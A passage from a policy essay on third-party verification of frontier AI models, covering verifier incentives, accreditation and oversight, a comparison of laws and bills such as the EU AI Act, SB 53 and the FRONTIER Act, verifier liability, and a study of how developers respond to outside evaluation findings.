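Scholl also doubts that customers will demand strict verifiers. People who buy a building want it to meet a good fire code because they would suffer in a fire. But the buyer of an AI model bears little of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon, and may see light checks as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

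Defenders can reply that licensing changes what verifiers compete on. If the government sets a demanding standard and removes verifiers that fall short, the rest can compete only on how well and how cheaply they meet it. Fathom concedes part of Scholl's point by saying that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. It also notes that Anthropic has proposed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

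Whether a verifier profits from leniency depends mainly on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose leniency brings in an extra $5 million a year, and losing its licence would cost the verifier $100 million. If only a disaster would expose it, and the chance of one is 1 percent a year, its expected loss is $1 million a year and leniency is profitable. If an overseer repeats enough of its tests to raise the chance of exposure to 20 percent a year, the expected loss rises to $20 million, which is more than leniency brings in.

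Scholl is therefore right about a market in which only disasters reveal which verifiers were bad. The problem is worse in frontier AI than in finance, because the harms that thresholds describe are meant never to happen. His argument is weaker against a scheme with frequent rechecks and assigned verifiers. He objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve methods. But verifiers could still compete for licences, and a regulator could give more work to those whose verdicts are most often confirmed when others repeat the tests.

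Politics may be a bigger obstacle than economics. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose their agencies. The FRONTIER Act likewise leaves the choice of verifier to the developer.

Scholl also objects to a claim by Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, that licensed verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl replies that evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't protected them from political attack. This is a fair warning about what governments may do with a verifier's verdict, but it applies equally to a government laboratory's verdict and isn't a reason to go without the facts.

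### Accreditation and an overseer

An accreditation body could check verifiers much as it checks the laboratories that test phone chargers, by looking at whether their staff are competent, whether they can keep secrets, and how they handle conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie want recognised accreditation bodies to do this once the field has standards for methods and evidence.

Until then, accreditation can establish that a verifier is qualified and well run, but not that its verdicts are right. An assessor can check a thermometer against a reference, but can't check a verifier's tests the same way, because nobody has a model known to give exactly "meaningful" help with a biological weapon.

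After Enron collapsed, the US Congress decided that accounting firms needed to be inspected as well as qualified. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Listed companies provide most of its funding through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

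The board's staff estimated that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff often pick audits that look risky, so the average audit is probably better. Even so, the figure shows that qualified firms with a legal duty can miss a lot, and that someone has to check their work to find out.

An overseer of AI verifiers could check their reports more thoroughly, because there would be so few. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each very large developer at least every six months. If six companies met the definition, there would be at least twelve reports a year, and an overseer with access to the models could repeat some of the tests behind each one.

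The bill contains parts of such a system. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the verifiers' independence and capacity. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Such a register helps people find a bad auditor's record, but it doesn't involve anyone repeating the auditor's work.

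### What the laws and bills require

Laws on frontier AI often call for an outsider to check whether a developer follows its own framework, which is different from checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For example, the developer of Model M might promise to run three biology tests and apply stronger protections if the model scores above 60 on any of them. A compliance auditor would check that the developer ran the tests and acted on the scores. If all three tests were badly designed, the developer could pass the audit even with a model well above the capability threshold.

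The table separates the two kinds of check. "Own framework" means that the outsider or the authorities check whether the developer followed the document it wrote.

| Instrument | What it provides for outside checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer must evaluate a model with systemic risk; the European Commission may evaluate it too, or appoint independent experts | The model, for systemic risk, without a fixed capability threshold |
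| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | The model, with risk levels that the developer defines |
| California SB 53 | Large developers describe how they use third parties and report how far outsiders took part | Own framework |
| California SB 813 (text as introduced in 2025) | Private bodies that the attorney general designates certify models and developers, who gain a defence in some lawsuits | The model and developer, against the private body's approved plan |
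| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Auditors enrol with the state | The auditors, not the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | A framework law along the lines of SB 53 | Own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with a state office to oversee large developers | Own framework |
| FRONTIER Act bill, yearly audit | An outside auditor with access to records, staff and systems | Own framework |
| FRONTIER Act bill, licensed verifier | Continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months | Whether the framework and protections are adequate |
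| White House accord (voluntary) | An external auditor, alongside internal controls and a board committee | The developer's controls |

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an outside check of a model against a threshold. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. They must define risk levels by what a model can do, and independent evaluators then help establish what it can do. But a company can skip the independent evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field of evaluators is small.

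None of the instruments clearly requires a third party to confirm or reject a statement such as "this model is below High in biology". The FRONTIER Act comes close. It would require each large developer to explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the developer's thresholds. But the developer would only have to explain the arrangement, and it sets the thresholds itself.

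Fathom says the federal proposal calls for verifiers to examine the models themselves, but it was describing an earlier draft, from June. The July bill gives licensed verifiers access to systems and includes questions about their benchmarks, but it defines their task as judging the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations. A verifier could probably meet that definition without running the model, unless later regulations required tests.

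#### Building on the developers' own documents

California's SB 53 relies on developers' own frameworks because companies hold most of the expertise. Singer and colleagues describe it as a "trust but verify" law. It lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then learn what works before writing stricter rules.

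The frameworks are a weak basis for compliance audits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria because new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. The Future of Life Institute says the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes leave unclear who has the authority to decide. Compliance audits can also put developers with ambitious frameworks at a disadvantage, because developers that promise less have fewer commitments they could violate.

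The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and licensed verifiers judge whether the frameworks are adequate. The bill defines protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a very broad question for a testing organisation, which would have to estimate the model's value to medicine or industry. A very useful model could also pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

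#### Who answers for a wrong verdict

The FRONTIER Act would largely protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe. People could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused it. Under this rule, patients like those who sued the certifier of PIP's breast implants would lose if the certifier had merely been careless.

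Without immunity, the best-qualified organisations might refuse the work, because no nonprofit could pay for the damage from a pandemic. But immunity removes one of the few incentives that doesn't depend on the regulator. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and the same could be true of a system that protects the verifiers. Immunity would be easier to defend if an overseer regularly repeated the verifiers' tests.

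The White House accord creates no legal duty, but it has had some effect, since ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI describes those commitments as independent assessments of its safety controls, which leaves out whether a model has reached a threshold.

### What happens after a finding

The FRONTIER Act sets out in unusual detail what happens after a licensed verifier reaches a finding. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't see it first and ask for changes. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must submit its response to the government and publish a summary and a redacted copy.

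Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of the model. A verifier that decides its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid must report this within seven days.

The leading developers disagree about how much power a finding should give the government. According to Fathom, which is promoting its own scheme, Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of a model if outside assessment finds an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's proposal, as Fathom describes it, has developers hire their own auditors and gives the government only an advisory role, so a developer could release a model despite an unfavourable verdict.

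#### A study of 1,120 findings

The best evidence on what developers do now comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They split the reports into individual findings, selected those that pointed to a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks, and looked for a public response to each.

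| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Those with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 |

The remaining 154 significant findings, or 86 percent, had no such response. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and that only one of those cases involved binding action.

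A company may have acted on a finding without leaving a public record. It may have fixed the problem without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, replaced the model with one that didn't have the fault, or described a new safeguard without saying whose report had prompted it. Some findings date from August 2026, so the companies had only a few months to respond before the study came out. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14 percent.

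The results also depend on the authors' judgment of what is significant and proportionate, and a company might honestly disagree that a finding was serious. The study covers many kinds of finding besides verdicts on thresholds, so it can't be used to estimate how often a developer ignores an outsider who reports that a model has crossed one.

The study shows that the public can't confirm that developers acted on most serious findings. A customer who reads that testers found a method of bypassing a model's filters, for example, usually can't find out whether that method still works. This weakens a common argument for voluntary arrangements, that publicity alone will make companies respond, because the public record doesn't show whether they do.

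The Belfer paper compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. UL already has such a procedure for chargers that fail an inspection.

OpenAI came close to this when it published a list of the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations. If developers published such a list after every outside report, with a date for each repair, the verifier could retest the items marked as fixed and readers could see which recommendations the company had rejected. Where details would help attackers, the developer could state only that a repair exists and that the verifier has confirmed it.
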